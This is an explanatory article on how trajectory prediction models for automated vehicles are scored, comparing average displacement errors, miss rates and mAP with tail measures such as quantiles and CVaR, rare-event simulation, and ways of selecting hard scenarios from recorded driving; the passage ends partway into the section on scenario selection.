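# Worst-case and average prediction accuracy in the evaluation of automated driving

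## Trajectory prediction in automated driving and how it is scored

Trajectory prediction is forecasting where a car, cyclist or pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, based on its past movement and its surroundings. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts because it has to commit to a path before it knows what everyone else will do. Researchers compare prediction models on large collections of recorded traffic, usually by the mean distance, in metres, between the forecast and recorded positions.

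Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that existing measures reflect only average performance over a test set. They concluded by calling for evaluation of "worst-case prediction accuracy under hard scenarios or adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. How much such an evaluation would add depends on what the existing measures already capture, and these differ more than the word "average" suggests.

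### From sensors to a forecast

Most automated vehicles run their software as a chain of modules. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the driverless-car races that a US defence research agency began in 2004. The perception module first detects objects in camera images and lidar (laser ranging) data and tracks them from frame to frame, recording a short history of each one's positions. The prediction module uses these histories, usually with a map, to forecast where each object will go. The planning module then computes a path for the automated vehicle itself, called the ego vehicle, that keeps clear of the forecast paths, and the control module converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. If the forecast wrongly puts a neighbouring car in the ego vehicle's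 lane, the planner may brake unnecessarily.

Prediction benchmarks test prediction separately from perception and planning. The models start from clean object histories, and no planner uses their output. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the American robotaxi company Waymo, the histories are cleaner than those available to a car on the road. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. They explain that an offline system produced the object tracks, using far more computing power than a vehicle carries and drawing on later sensor data as well as earlier.

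Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules of the company's public benchmark, describes a typical task. The model receives one second of motion history and the local map, and must forecast the motion of up to eight road users over the next eight seconds, at half-second intervals. The history gives each object's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second. The map contains lane centres, lane boundaries, stop signs and crosswalks, and the dataset also includes the state of the traffic lights.

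A model normally returns several paths for each road user, each with a confidence score, because the same second of motion can lead to different futures. A driver at a junction, for example, may yield or go. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mode-as-Sequence* that the scores need not add up to one, since planning requires only a ranking of the paths. They also note that each recorded scene contains only the future that happened, so a forecast of six possible futures has to be graded against a single outcome.

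### Displacement errors

For a model that returns one path the grading is simple. Let $s_t$ be the road user's true position at time step $t$, let $\hat{s}_t$ be the forecast position, and let $T$ be the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T\rVert$$

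Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s, and a model forecasts that it will slow a little and drift to the left. The first coordinate below is the distance ahead, and the second is the distance to the left.

| Time | True position (m) | Forecast position (m) | Distance between them (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | (5, 0) | (4.7, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 1.0 s | (10, 0) | (9.1, 1.2) | 1.5 |
| 1.5 s | (15, 0) | (13.2, 2.4) | 3.0 |
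| 2.0 s | (20, 0) | (17.0, 4.0) | 5.0 |

The four distances add up to 10 m, so the ADE is 2.5 m. The FDE is the last distance, 5 m, which puts the final predicted position about one lane over from the car's actual position. The ADE is half the FDE here because the errors at the early steps have had little time to grow and lower the mean.

### Picking the best path after the fact

With $K$ forecast paths, the standard practice is to compare all of them with the recording and keep only the closest. That gives the minimum average displacement error and the minimum final displacement error:

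$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_t - s_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_{k}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_T - s_T\rVert$$

If the model in the example also predicted a second path, straight ahead but slightly too slow, that path might fall 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m short at the four steps. Its ADE of 0.5 m and FDE of 0.8 m would then become the scores for the scene. The predicted drift to the left would not affect the scores, even if the model gave it a confidence of 0.9 and the straight path 0.1.

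Scoring only the best of the $K$ paths is lenient, because the best path is chosen using the outcome, which a planner does not know when it has to act. Still, a model that correctly offers both "yield" and "go" should not be penalized because the driver could only do one of them. But the leniency grows with $K$. Ettinger and colleagues ran their best baseline with between 1 and 24 paths and found that minADE "artificially improves" as the number rises, since one good path is enough to lower it.

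The size of $K$ also matters for a vehicle. According to Zhou and colleagues, many industrial systems pass no more than three paths to the planner, while the Waymo and Argoverse benchmarks score six. When they trained their own model to produce three paths instead of six, the share of road users for whom no path came close enough rose from 12.1% to 19.7%. For QCNet, a widely used model from 2023, it rose from 12.5% to 20.1%.

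Papers also differ in how they compute minADE and minFDE. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026) selects the best of six paths separately for each measure, so the average error and the final error can come from different paths. Wang and colleagues use one "most accurate" path for both formulas and identify it by its endpoint. For the same predictions, separate selection never gives a higher minADE than endpoint selection.

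Some measures also use the confidence score. Brier-minFDE adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the confidence of the closest path. In the example, the closest path was ranked last, with a confidence of 0.1, so the score rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.81 = 1.61. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists Brier-minFDE among the official measures for Argoverse, a pair of benchmark datasets recorded in American cities.

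### Averaging over scenes

Each of these formulas gives a number for one road user in one scene. A benchmark then averages these numbers over the whole test set, which can hide large errors. Suppose that, in a test set of 1,000 scenes, one model is off by 0.6 m in every scene, while another is off by 0.4 m in 990 scenes and by 20 m in the other ten. Their mean errors are 0.600 m and 0.596 m, so the second model ranks first.

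The published figure usually involves further averaging. Zhou and colleagues' model, for example, has a minADE of 0.57 m on Waymo, which is the mean of 0.68 m for vehicles, 0.34 m for pedestrians and 0.69 m for cyclists. Each of these is itself a mean over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds. The error depends heavily on the horizon. On a set of interacting road users, a simple baseline from Ettinger and colleagues had a vehicle minADE of 0.65 m at three seconds and 4.16 m at eight.

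What the test set consists of matters too. In ordinary traffic most vehicles drive straight at a constant speed, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, and a model can do well on such scenes by assuming that nothing will change. Waymo therefore selected road users for its test set with a bias against straight paths and constant speeds. A model that assumes constant velocity has an eight-second minADE of 11.0 m for vehicles there, against 1.34 m for the best learned baseline. (The comparison flatters the learned model somewhat, since it had six paths to choose from and the constant-velocity model had one.)

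### Misses and mean average precision

The miss rate measures only whether forecasts were good enough. It is the share of road users for whom none of the $K$ predicted paths is within a set distance of the true path. The first Argoverse dataset uses a fixed limit of 2 m at the endpoint. In the example, the straight path is within that limit and the drifting path is not, so the scene counts as a hit.

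Waymo's limits widen with time, and are twice as wide along the direction of travel as across it:

| Forecast time | Sideways limit | Lengthwise limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 8 s | 3.0 m | 6.0 m |

These limits apply to road users that start out faster than 11 m/s. Below 1.4 m/s the limits are half as wide, and they increase linearly between the two speeds. So a forecast that places a fast car 5.9 m behind its true position after eight seconds still counts as a hit. Forecasts that are 7 m and 40 m off each count as one miss, because miss rate does not measure the size of the error.

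Waymo builds its main measure, mean average precision (mAP), on this rule. The calculation begins by sorting the road users into eight classes according to the path they really took: straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn, right U-turn and stationary. Within each class it puts all the forecast paths into one list, the most confident first. Going down the list, it tracks precision, the share of paths so far that were hits, and recall, the share of road users for whom a hit has turned up. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

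$$\text{AP} = \sum_{m}\bigl(R_m - R_{m-1}\bigr)\,P_m \qquad\qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c=1}^{8}\text{AP}_c$$

$R_m$ is the recall at the $m$-th confidence threshold, $P_m$ is the precision at that threshold, slightly smoothed by a convention from image recognition, and $c$ runs over the eight classes. Only the most confident hit for each road user counts as correct. Plain mAP counts any further hit for the same road user as an error, while a variant called soft mAP excludes it. Waymo ranks its leaderboard by soft mAP, averaged over the three forecast times and the types of road user.

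Unlike minADE, average precision depends on the confidence assigned to each path. In the two-path example, suppose the wrong path has confidence 0.9 and the right one 0.1. In the list for that one car, precision and recall are both zero after the first entry. After the second, precision is one half and recall is one, so the average precision is 0.5. Swapping the confidences would raise it to 1 but leave minADE at 0.5 m. Adding paths also stops improving mAP at some point, which in Ettinger and colleagues' test was three paths for the shorter forecasts and six for the eight-second forecasts.

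Not all benchmarks are plain averages over scenes, since Waymo's mAP averages over classes. If U-turns made up 1% of a test set, they would have 1% of the weight in a mean displacement error. In Waymo's mAP, left and right U-turns are two of eight classes and together carry a quarter of the weight. This is a deliberate correction for rare behaviour, and it predates Zhang and colleagues' paper. However, the classes describe only the shape of a path, so a driver who runs a red light at speed is classed as "straight" along with thousands of uneventful drivers.

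### Main datasets and leading models

Most published results use one of four datasets, each with official splits and scoring rules. The figures are from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Recorded driving | History given | Forecast length | Paths scored ($K$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 hours | 1 s | 8 s | 6 |
| Argoverse | 320 hours | 2 s | 3 s | 6 |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 hours | 5 s | 6 s | 1 and 6 |
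| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | 2 s | 6 s | 5 and 10 |

Errors from different rows are not comparable, since a three-second forecast is much easier than an eight-second one. Researchers also use older recordings that have no official benchmark, such as NGSIM, which covers 45 minutes of traffic on two American highways.

The ranking of prediction models depends on the measure. In the Waymo results that Zhou and colleagues collected in May 2026, MTR v3, which combines several models and uses lidar data directly, has the highest soft mAP on the test set, 0.497. Their own model, ModeSeq, reached 0.474 without lidar. On the validation set, QCNet has a better minADE than a single-model version of MTR v3 (0.51 m against 0.58 m) but a worse mAP (0.445 against 0.459).

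Models now differ little in average error. *UniMotion* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with seven others on Waymo's test set, and all eight have a minADE between 0.57 and 0.61 m. A difference of three or four centimetres seems unlikely to matter to a planner, at least if it is spread evenly over scenes, but the average does not show whether it is. There is more room for improvement in forecasting interacting road users jointly. A parallel version of ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 challenge on that task with a miss rate of 37.8%, where a joint forecast counts as a miss if even one road user's predicted path is wrong.

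There is no single up-to-date ranking for 2026. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition this year, although the leaderboards stay open. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (2026) reports that the official Argoverse 2 leaderboard no longer takes submissions. New Argoverse 2 results therefore come from researchers' own runs on public data. QCNet remains a common starting point, and both *A Unified Framework* and *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction*, published in August 2026, build on it.

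### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

All the measures so far are for open-loop testing, which compares the software's output with a recording and doesn't let that output affect the scene. In closed-loop testing, the ego vehicle acts on the output in a simulator, the scene changes, and the software has to forecast and plan again from the vehicle's new position.

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes an open-loop and a closed-loop test of one planner. In the open-loop test, the planner computes a five-second path from the current state and the forecasts, and the score is its distance from the path the recorded vehicle drove. In the closed-loop test, the simulated ego vehicle carries out the first action of its plan, updates its position and repeats the process. The loop is only partly closed because the other road users keep to their recorded paths, whereas real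 drivers would react if the ego vehicle braked or cut in.

Average displacement error (ADE) can penalise a harmless error more than one that affects safety. For example, a forecast that is several metres off for a car the ego vehicle will never meet scores worse than one that is half a metre off for a car it is about to pass. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that better prediction on its own does not necessarily improve the whole system, and some researchers have proposed measures that weight an error by its effect on the planner.

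### Average, tail, hard-subset and adversarial error

Zhang and colleagues' phrase "hard scenarios or adversarial examples" covers two different things, and both differ from the largest errors on an ordinary test set. Four quantities need separate names. The average benchmark error is the mean of an error measure over all the scenes in a test set. The tail error is the error in the worst few per cent of those scenes, ranked by forecast error; its mean over a stated fraction is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The error on a hard subset is the error over scenes selected by a stated criterion, such as a sharp turn or a close interaction, whether or not the model did badly on them. The adversarial error is the error after somebody has altered a road user's motion history, within stated limits, to make the forecast as wrong as possible.

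Anyone with the forecasts and the recording can compute the average error and the tail error. Waymo's test set has 44,920 scenarios, so the worst 1% is about 449 scenarios. The error on a hard subset also depends on how the evaluator defined "hard", and an adversarial error depends on which alterations the tester allowed.

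## What an average error hides and how to measure the largest errors

Most recorded driving is easy to forecast. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) sorted the trajectories in Waymo's dataset by type and found that about 53% came from road users that stood still throughout. A model gets those right by predicting no motion. Each one counts as much toward the mean error as the path of a pedestrian who steps into the road, although the pedestrian is far more likely to get hurt. If most of the harm comes from a small share of scenes, a model can fail in many of those scenes and still have a low mean error.

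Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues describe an automated vehicle on a crowded street with ten other road users. The model forecasts eight accurately: pedestrians on the pavement and at marked crossings, and cyclists and cars that keep to their lanes. It wrongly forecasts the other two, who are pedestrians crossing the road elsewhere. Its average error is low, so under standard practice it would count as suitable for crowded streets. But only two of the ten road users are relevant to the vehicle, and one of them is a pedestrian whose path the model got wrong.

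Neural forecasting models typically seem to make a few very large errors. Kozerawski, Sharan and Yu (2022), in *Taming the Long Tail of Deep Probabilistic Forecasting*, found such errors in forecasts of electricity demand and of the movements of pedestrians and cars. Rare events explain some of these errors. But when they generated artificial data from a sine wave, which contained no rare events, a neural network still made a few large errors, while a simple linear method did not. They suspect that training makes the network fit the easy examples too closely.

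### Errors by type of trajectory

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues compared three models on Waymo's data. The simplest assumes constant velocity. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, and it uses only the road user's own past motion. The third, MotionCNN, also uses the map and the surrounding traffic, and it came third in Waymo's 2021 prediction challenge. MotionCNN had an advantage in the comparison because it predicted six paths, while the other two models predicted one each.

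On the trajectories that Waymo selected for its challenge, MotionCNN has the lowest error for vehicles. Those trajectories are only about 7% of the dataset, and on the rest MotionCNN does worse than the constant-velocity model. The table gives the mean minADE for vehicles, in metres.

| Vehicle trajectories | Constant velocity | LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for Waymo's challenge | 3.89 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
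| Not selected | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Standing still throughout | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Standing, then starting to move | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| First detected 0.1 s before the forecast | 1.32 | 1.45 | 2.75 |

This comparison of the two networks' designs is unfair because MotionCNN was trained only on the selected trajectories, about 0.1% of which are stationary, while the LSTM was trained on all trajectories. With more parked cars in its training data, MotionCNN would presumably stop predicting that they will move. Still, its average error of 1.48 m, the best result, gave no sign of this weakness.

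Separate averages for each type of trajectory can mislead too. For vehicles that start to move, the constant-velocity model has the lowest error, yet it never predicts that a standing vehicle will start. Its error may be low because many of these vehicles stand still for most of the eight seconds. The ranking also changes with the forecast time. At 0.1 seconds, the constant-velocity model is more accurate for vehicles than the LSTM (0.034 m against 0.051 m), but by 1.1 seconds it is much less accurate. Engineers would care about the short forecasts for emergency braking and the long ones for fuel economy.

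Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also looked at the largest errors. For the selected vehicles at 7.6 seconds, MotionCNN has a lower mean minADE than the LSTM (3.64 m against 5.31 m) but a larger worst error (150 m against 120 m).

### Quantiles, CVaR, worst-group error and the maximum

Another pair of models, tested on 1,000 scenes, can be used to compare the alternatives to the mean. Model A is off by 0.5 m in 990 scenes and by 12 m in the other ten. Model B is off by 0.6 m in the 990 and by 3 m in the ten. The mean error is 0.615 m for A and 0.624 m for B, so A ranks first. A's error is 0.1 m smaller than B's in each of the 990 scenes, or 99 m in total, and 9 m larger in each of the other ten, or 90 m in total. A difference of 10 cm would hardly affect a planner's decisions, whereas an error of 12 m is more than three lane widths.

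Several measures describe the large errors directly. Let $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be the errors in $n$ scenes, and let $e_{(1)} \ge e_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge e_{(n)}$ be the same errors sorted from largest to smallest. The $\alpha$-quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is the smallest value that at least a share $\alpha$ of the errors do not exceed:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\Bigl\{x : \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : e_i \le x\} \ge \alpha\Bigr\}$$

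CVaR averages the $k$ largest errors, where $k=(1-\alpha)n$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}$$

Worst-group error requires the evaluator to divide the scenes into groups $G_1, G_2, \dots$, and it is the mean error in whichever group has the highest one:

$$\text{worst-group error} = \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|G_g|}\sum_{i\in G_g} e_i$$

The maximum is just $e_{(1)}$. The two models compare as follows, in metres:

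| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.615 | 0.624 |
| 98% quantile | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 99.5% quantile | 12 | 3 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.8 | 1.08 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 12 | 3 |
| Maximum | 12 | 3 |

The quantile depends heavily on the cut-off. At 98%, A ranks first, and it would still rank first if its ten bad errors were 120 m each, because the size of errors beyond the cut-off does not affect the quantile. At exactly 99%, the result also depends on the formula. The formula above, which follows the finance paper *Deep Hedging of Long-Term Financial Derivatives* (2020), gives A a quantile of 0.5 m. The formula that *AMEND* (Mercurius, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) uses for trajectory prediction gives 12 m.

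CVaR depends on the size of the errors beyond the cut-off, so reducing any of the worst errors improves a model's CVaR. However, a single outlier can change it greatly. Suppose a faulty recording makes every model 150 m wrong in one of the ten bad scenes. The worst-1% CVaR then rises from 12 m to 25.8 m for A and from 3 m to 17.7 m for B. The maximum error is 150 m for both models, so it no longer distinguishes them. The 99.5% quantiles are still 12 m and 3 m.

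Worst-group error is fairly stable if every group is large, but it depends on how the scenes are grouped. If all ten bad scenes are among 20 U-turns, A's mean error for U-turns is 6.25 m and B's is 1.8 m. If the evaluator instead groups the scenes by weather and the bad ones are spread evenly across the groups, each group has about the same mean as the whole set, and A ranks first again. A model's worst-group error therefore improves only when the model gets better at something the evaluator thought to separate.

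The maximum error also depends on the number of scenes tested. If a model makes a 50 m error in one scene out of 10,000, a test set of 1,000 scenes has about a 10% chance of including such a scene, while a set of 100,000 almost certainly includes one. The same model would look much worse on the larger set, so maxima from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

### Tail measures in prediction research

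Papers on rare driving situations often call them the "long tail" and report a "top k%" error, the mean error on the k% of scenes that are hardest according to a reference model. Mercurius and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a classical method that extrapolates smooth motion, as the reference model. They acknowledge that the choice of reference model determines which scenes count as hard, and that a new model can improve on those scenes while getting worse elsewhere, so they also report the 97% quantile of each model's own errors.

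Mercurius and colleagues' results suggest that the scenes ranked hardest by a Kalman filter are often not the ones where their baseline model makes its largest errors. They tested on pedestrian recordings and scored the best of 20 predicted paths. On the filter's hardest 1% of scenes, the baseline has a mean final error of 0.89 m. But the 97% quantile of its final error over all scenes is 1.18 m, so about 3% of its errors are at least that large, and the mean of its worst 1% must be above 1.18 m. Their proposed mixture of specialised networks cuts the mean final error on the filter's hardest 1% by 16%, to 0.75 m, but cuts the 97% quantile by only 6%, to 1.11 m.

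Tail measures can also rank the same methods differently. Kozerawski and colleagues suggest reporting the 95%, 98% and 99% quantiles and the maximum, along with skewness and kurtosis, which describe how lopsided and heavy-tailed the errors are. They warn against reading skewness and kurtosis without the mean, since a model that is bad everywhere can have a low kurtosis. When they tried three new training methods on electricity data, one had the best 98% quantile, another the best 99% quantile, and the third the smallest maximum. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these results could have presented any of the three as the best.

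*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (Park, Surana and colleagues, 2025) reports larger tests on road traffic. Its method, GALTraj, first trains a model in the usual way and identifies the road users for whom the model's error exceeds a threshold. A generative model then creates variants of those scenes. The badly predicted road user stays close to its recorded motion, while the others move more freely, within limits that prevent collisions and keep them on the road. GALTraj adds these variants to the training data and repeats the cycle.

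Park and colleagues report the top 1% error, using a pre-trained prediction model to rate difficulty, and the 99.9% quantile. They also report a false prediction ratio, FPR5, which measures how often extreme errors occur using a threshold of 5, much like a miss rate with a loose limit. The table gives their results for QCNet on Waymo. The top 1% error and the quantile are for minADE, so they are not directly comparable with the overall minFDE.

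| Training method | Overall minFDE (m) | Top 1% error (m) | 99.9% quantile (m) | FPR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.654 | 4.81 | 8.42 | 0.42 |
| Resampling | 0.668 | 4.30 | 8.01 | 0.38 |
| Decoder retraining | 0.645 | 4.45 | 8.42 | 0.43 |
| GALTraj | 0.558 | 3.43 | 6.05 | 0.22 |

Resampling, which shows the model the hard scenes more often, improves all three tail measures but makes the overall error worse, so someone who looked only at the average would reject it. GALTraj improves both the tail measures and the overall error. On Argoverse 2, it lowers the overall error by only 4%, from 0.545 m to 0.524 m, but it cuts FPR5, a measure of extreme errors, by nearly half, from 0.35 to 0.19.

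The row for decoder retraining, which retrains only the last part of the network on a more balanced set of scenes, supports Mercurius and colleagues' warning. The top 1% error falls by 0.36 m, but the 99.9% quantile stays the same and FPR5 rises slightly. Apparently the model improved on the scenes chosen in advance and made new large errors elsewhere. Selection may also explain some of the improvement. If scenes are in the top 1% because one model did badly on them, that is partly bad luck, and almost any other model will do somewhat better there. The quantile and FPR5 avoid this problem because they use each model's own errors.

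### Sample size and the curse of rarity

Tail measures need many scenes, and dangerous ones are scarce. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains a driver running a red light. A random sample of 100,000 scenes will have about ten of them, and a sample the size of Waymo's test set four or five. If a model handles all ten without a failure, its true failure rate $p$ could still be high. The chance of ten independent successes is $(1-p)^{10}$, and setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

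$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A perfect record on ten cases is still consistent with a failure rate of 25%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, which means about 3 million scenes if one scene in 10,000 contains such a case. This assumes that the cases are independent, and ten red-light runners at the same junction on the same afternoon provide less evidence than ten independent cases.

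Estimates of extreme quantiles also depend on very few observations. In 1,000 scenes, the 99.9% quantile is the second-largest error. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes that extreme quantiles of simulated forecasts also need large samples to be stable. Statisticians can fit a curve to the large values they have and extrapolate to rarer ones, but this adds uncertainty. In an application in *Time-Varying Tails* (2026), a statistical paper on risk measurement, treating the starting point of the extrapolation as known understated the standard error by 11% to 62%.

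Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the real difficulty is the extreme rarity of dangerous events and the many ways traffic varies, from weather and road layout to human behaviour, rather than the "long tail" shape of the distribution. Most of the data therefore contain almost no information about dangerous events. In perception tasks, they write, ordinary cases can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem grows as vehicles improve, because a safer vehicle has fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022), in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would drive about 100 million miles per fatality.

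The preprint also contains a mathematical argument about training. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only the dangerous examples contain useful information about safety, and that the ordinary ones add only noise that averages to zero. If a share $\rho$ of the examples is dangerous, then under a further independence assumption the estimate from all the data has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of an estimate that uses only the dangerous ones. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. The obvious remedy is to concentrate on the dangerous examples, but somebody has to identify them. According to the preprint, crashes alone are not enough, because a system also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing.

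### The case for the average

The mean error is useful when the test scenes are a fair sample of the driving that a vehicle will do, because it then estimates the error to expect in the next scene. Similarly, the mean harm per scene multiplied by the number of scenes gives the total harm for a fleet. Rare scenes then count in proportion to how often they occur, as they should if the aim is to keep total harm low. A failure that is ten times rarer has to be ten times worse to deserve the same attention. The maximum error depends only on one scene, which may never happen again.

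The mean also uses all of the data, whereas a worst-1% CVaR leaves out the size of 99% of the errors. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that averages make models easy to compare and that a lower average error shows greater accuracy on average. A defender of the mean could add that the example of models A and B misuses it. The two means differ by 0.009 m, with a standard error of about 0.029 m, so the models are effectively tied. A leaderboard would rank A first only because it reports the means to three decimal places.

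Bad labels are another reason not to rely on the maximum error, and Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues' figures probably reflect one. For vehicles at 1.1 seconds, the largest final errors of the three models are 72.9 m, 65.0 m and 65.3 m. A car would have to depart from its forecast at over 200 km/h to end up 65 m from its forecast position in that time. Three very different models are unlikely to have made nearly the same implausible forecast, so the recorded position is probably wrong and these maximum errors mostly measure the quality of the recording.

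But the defence assumes that the test scenes reflect real exposure, which they don't if the selection is biased against uneventful driving, as Waymo's is. If the 7% share of selected trajectories holds for vehicles, reweighting the two parts of Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues' results gives a mean error of about 0.51 m for the LSTM, 0.85 m for MotionCNN and 0.87 m for constant velocity. MotionCNN easily beats the LSTM on the benchmark, but in this rough estimate of everyday traffic it does worse than the LSTM and barely better than the constant-velocity model. A benchmark average therefore doesn't estimate expected performance or measure performance in danger.

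The other weak point is that the size of an error in metres does not measure the harm it causes. A plain mean counts one error of 12 m the same as 24 errors of 0.5 m. If harm grew with the square of the error, model B would be far ahead, with a mean squared error of 0.45 against 1.69 for A. Tail measures have the same problem because they also rank scenes by distance. Liu and Feng point out that even a small error in forecasting a jaywalking pedestrian can lead to a missed alarm and an accident. The argument from concentrated harm therefore supports giving more weight to dangerous scenes, which are only roughly the same as the scenes with the largest errors.

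### Estimating the probability of failure

Rare-event simulation is an alternative to both the mean and the worst case. It estimates how often a system will fail, by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, turned to it because they considered it unreasonable to demand safety in every possible scenario. Any vehicle can be hit by another driver, and people disagree about when to excuse the vehicle. They measured instead the probability that a safety score $f$ falls to a threshold $\gamma$ or below in ordinary traffic:

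$$p_\gamma = P_0\bigl(f(X) \le \gamma\bigr)$$

$X$ is one simulated situation, $P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary traffic, and $f$ is the shortest time to collision during the run. Plain simulation draws situations from $P_0$ and counts failures. It needs about $1/(p_\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ runs to estimate the failure probability $p_\gamma$ with a relative error of $\varepsilon$. For a probability of one in 100,000 and a relative error of 10%, that is 10 million runs.

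Importance sampling reduces this number. It draws situations from another distribution $Q$ in which failures are more common, and weights each one by how much more or less likely it is in real traffic. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains why the result is still unbiased. With $p_0$ and $q$ as the two probability densities, the weights exactly cancel the change of distribution:

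$$p_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\frac{p_0(X)}{q(X)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\le\gamma\}\right]$$

Suppose red-light runners appear in one real scene out of 10,000, and a tester puts them in half of 2,000 simulations. Each of those 1,000 runs gets a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. If 50 of them end in a crash and none of the other runs do, the estimated crash probability is 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 2,000, or five in a million. With plain simulation, 2,000 runs would probably have included no red-light runners. However, the 1,000 ordinary runs without a crash cannot rule out another kind of accident that happens once in 1,000 scenes, which is 200 times the estimated crash probability.

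O'Kelly and colleagues therefore searched automatically for dangerous situations. Their procedure simulates a batch, takes the most dangerous 1%, shifts the sampling distribution towards those, and repeats. They applied it to six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of motorway. The procedure learned to box in the ego vehicle and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%, and it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

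The gain in precision was smaller. With 100,000 runs, the new method estimated the probability of a time to collision under 0.14 seconds at 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. Plain simulation gave 20 in a million with a standard error of 14.1 from the same number of runs, and 12.4 with a standard error of 3.1 from 1.3 million runs. For a less extreme threshold of 0.20 seconds, the two methods were about equally precise at 100,000 runs.

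Another technique, multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It estimates how often a simulated run gets fairly close to an accident, then how often such a run gets even closer, and multiplies these probabilities. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in a million, though no single stage requires a rare event. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines this technique with formally stated traffic rules, which are used to score how close each run came to breaking them. In its tests, this method outperformed both plain simulation and importance sampling.

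These studies test whole vehicles or driving systems, but their methods apply to any score. If $f$ were the negative of the forecast error, the same methods would estimate how often that error exceeds a threshold such as 5 m. Like an average, this estimate has the advantage of weighting each failure by how likely it is, but thousands of easy scenes can't hide the failures.

However, the accuracy of these estimates depends on the model of ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on NGSIM, a small set of American highway recordings, so probabilities of around one in 100,000 depend on how those drivers behave in situations that the recordings may never have contained. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that such recordings often leave out rare behaviour, which they tried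 to supply with a theory of how people with limited rationality drive. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that a wrong traffic model can still help to find dangerous scenarios, even if the probabilities are wrong. According to Liu and Feng, importance sampling also becomes very inefficient in complex traffic, which is why many tests cover only short stretches of driving with a few other vehicles.

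## Choosing hard scenarios from recorded driving

Recordings show what real road users did, so an evaluator can test on them without a model of traffic, but still needs a rule for deciding which scenes count as hard. Researchers have based such rules on forecast error, collision risk, abruptness of movement and rarity, and these rules select largely different scenes.

A selection rule cannot find scenarios that are missing from the recordings. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* that the data contain no fatal collisions.

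### High error of a learned model

The most direct way to choose hard scenarios is to run an existing prediction model on every scene and keep the few per cent with the largest errors. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for nuScenes and for ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings. It uses Trajectron++, a neural network from 2020, and keeps the 1% to 5% of samples with the largest minFDE. Because this rule selects samples only by Trajectron++'s error, it can also select faulty recordings.

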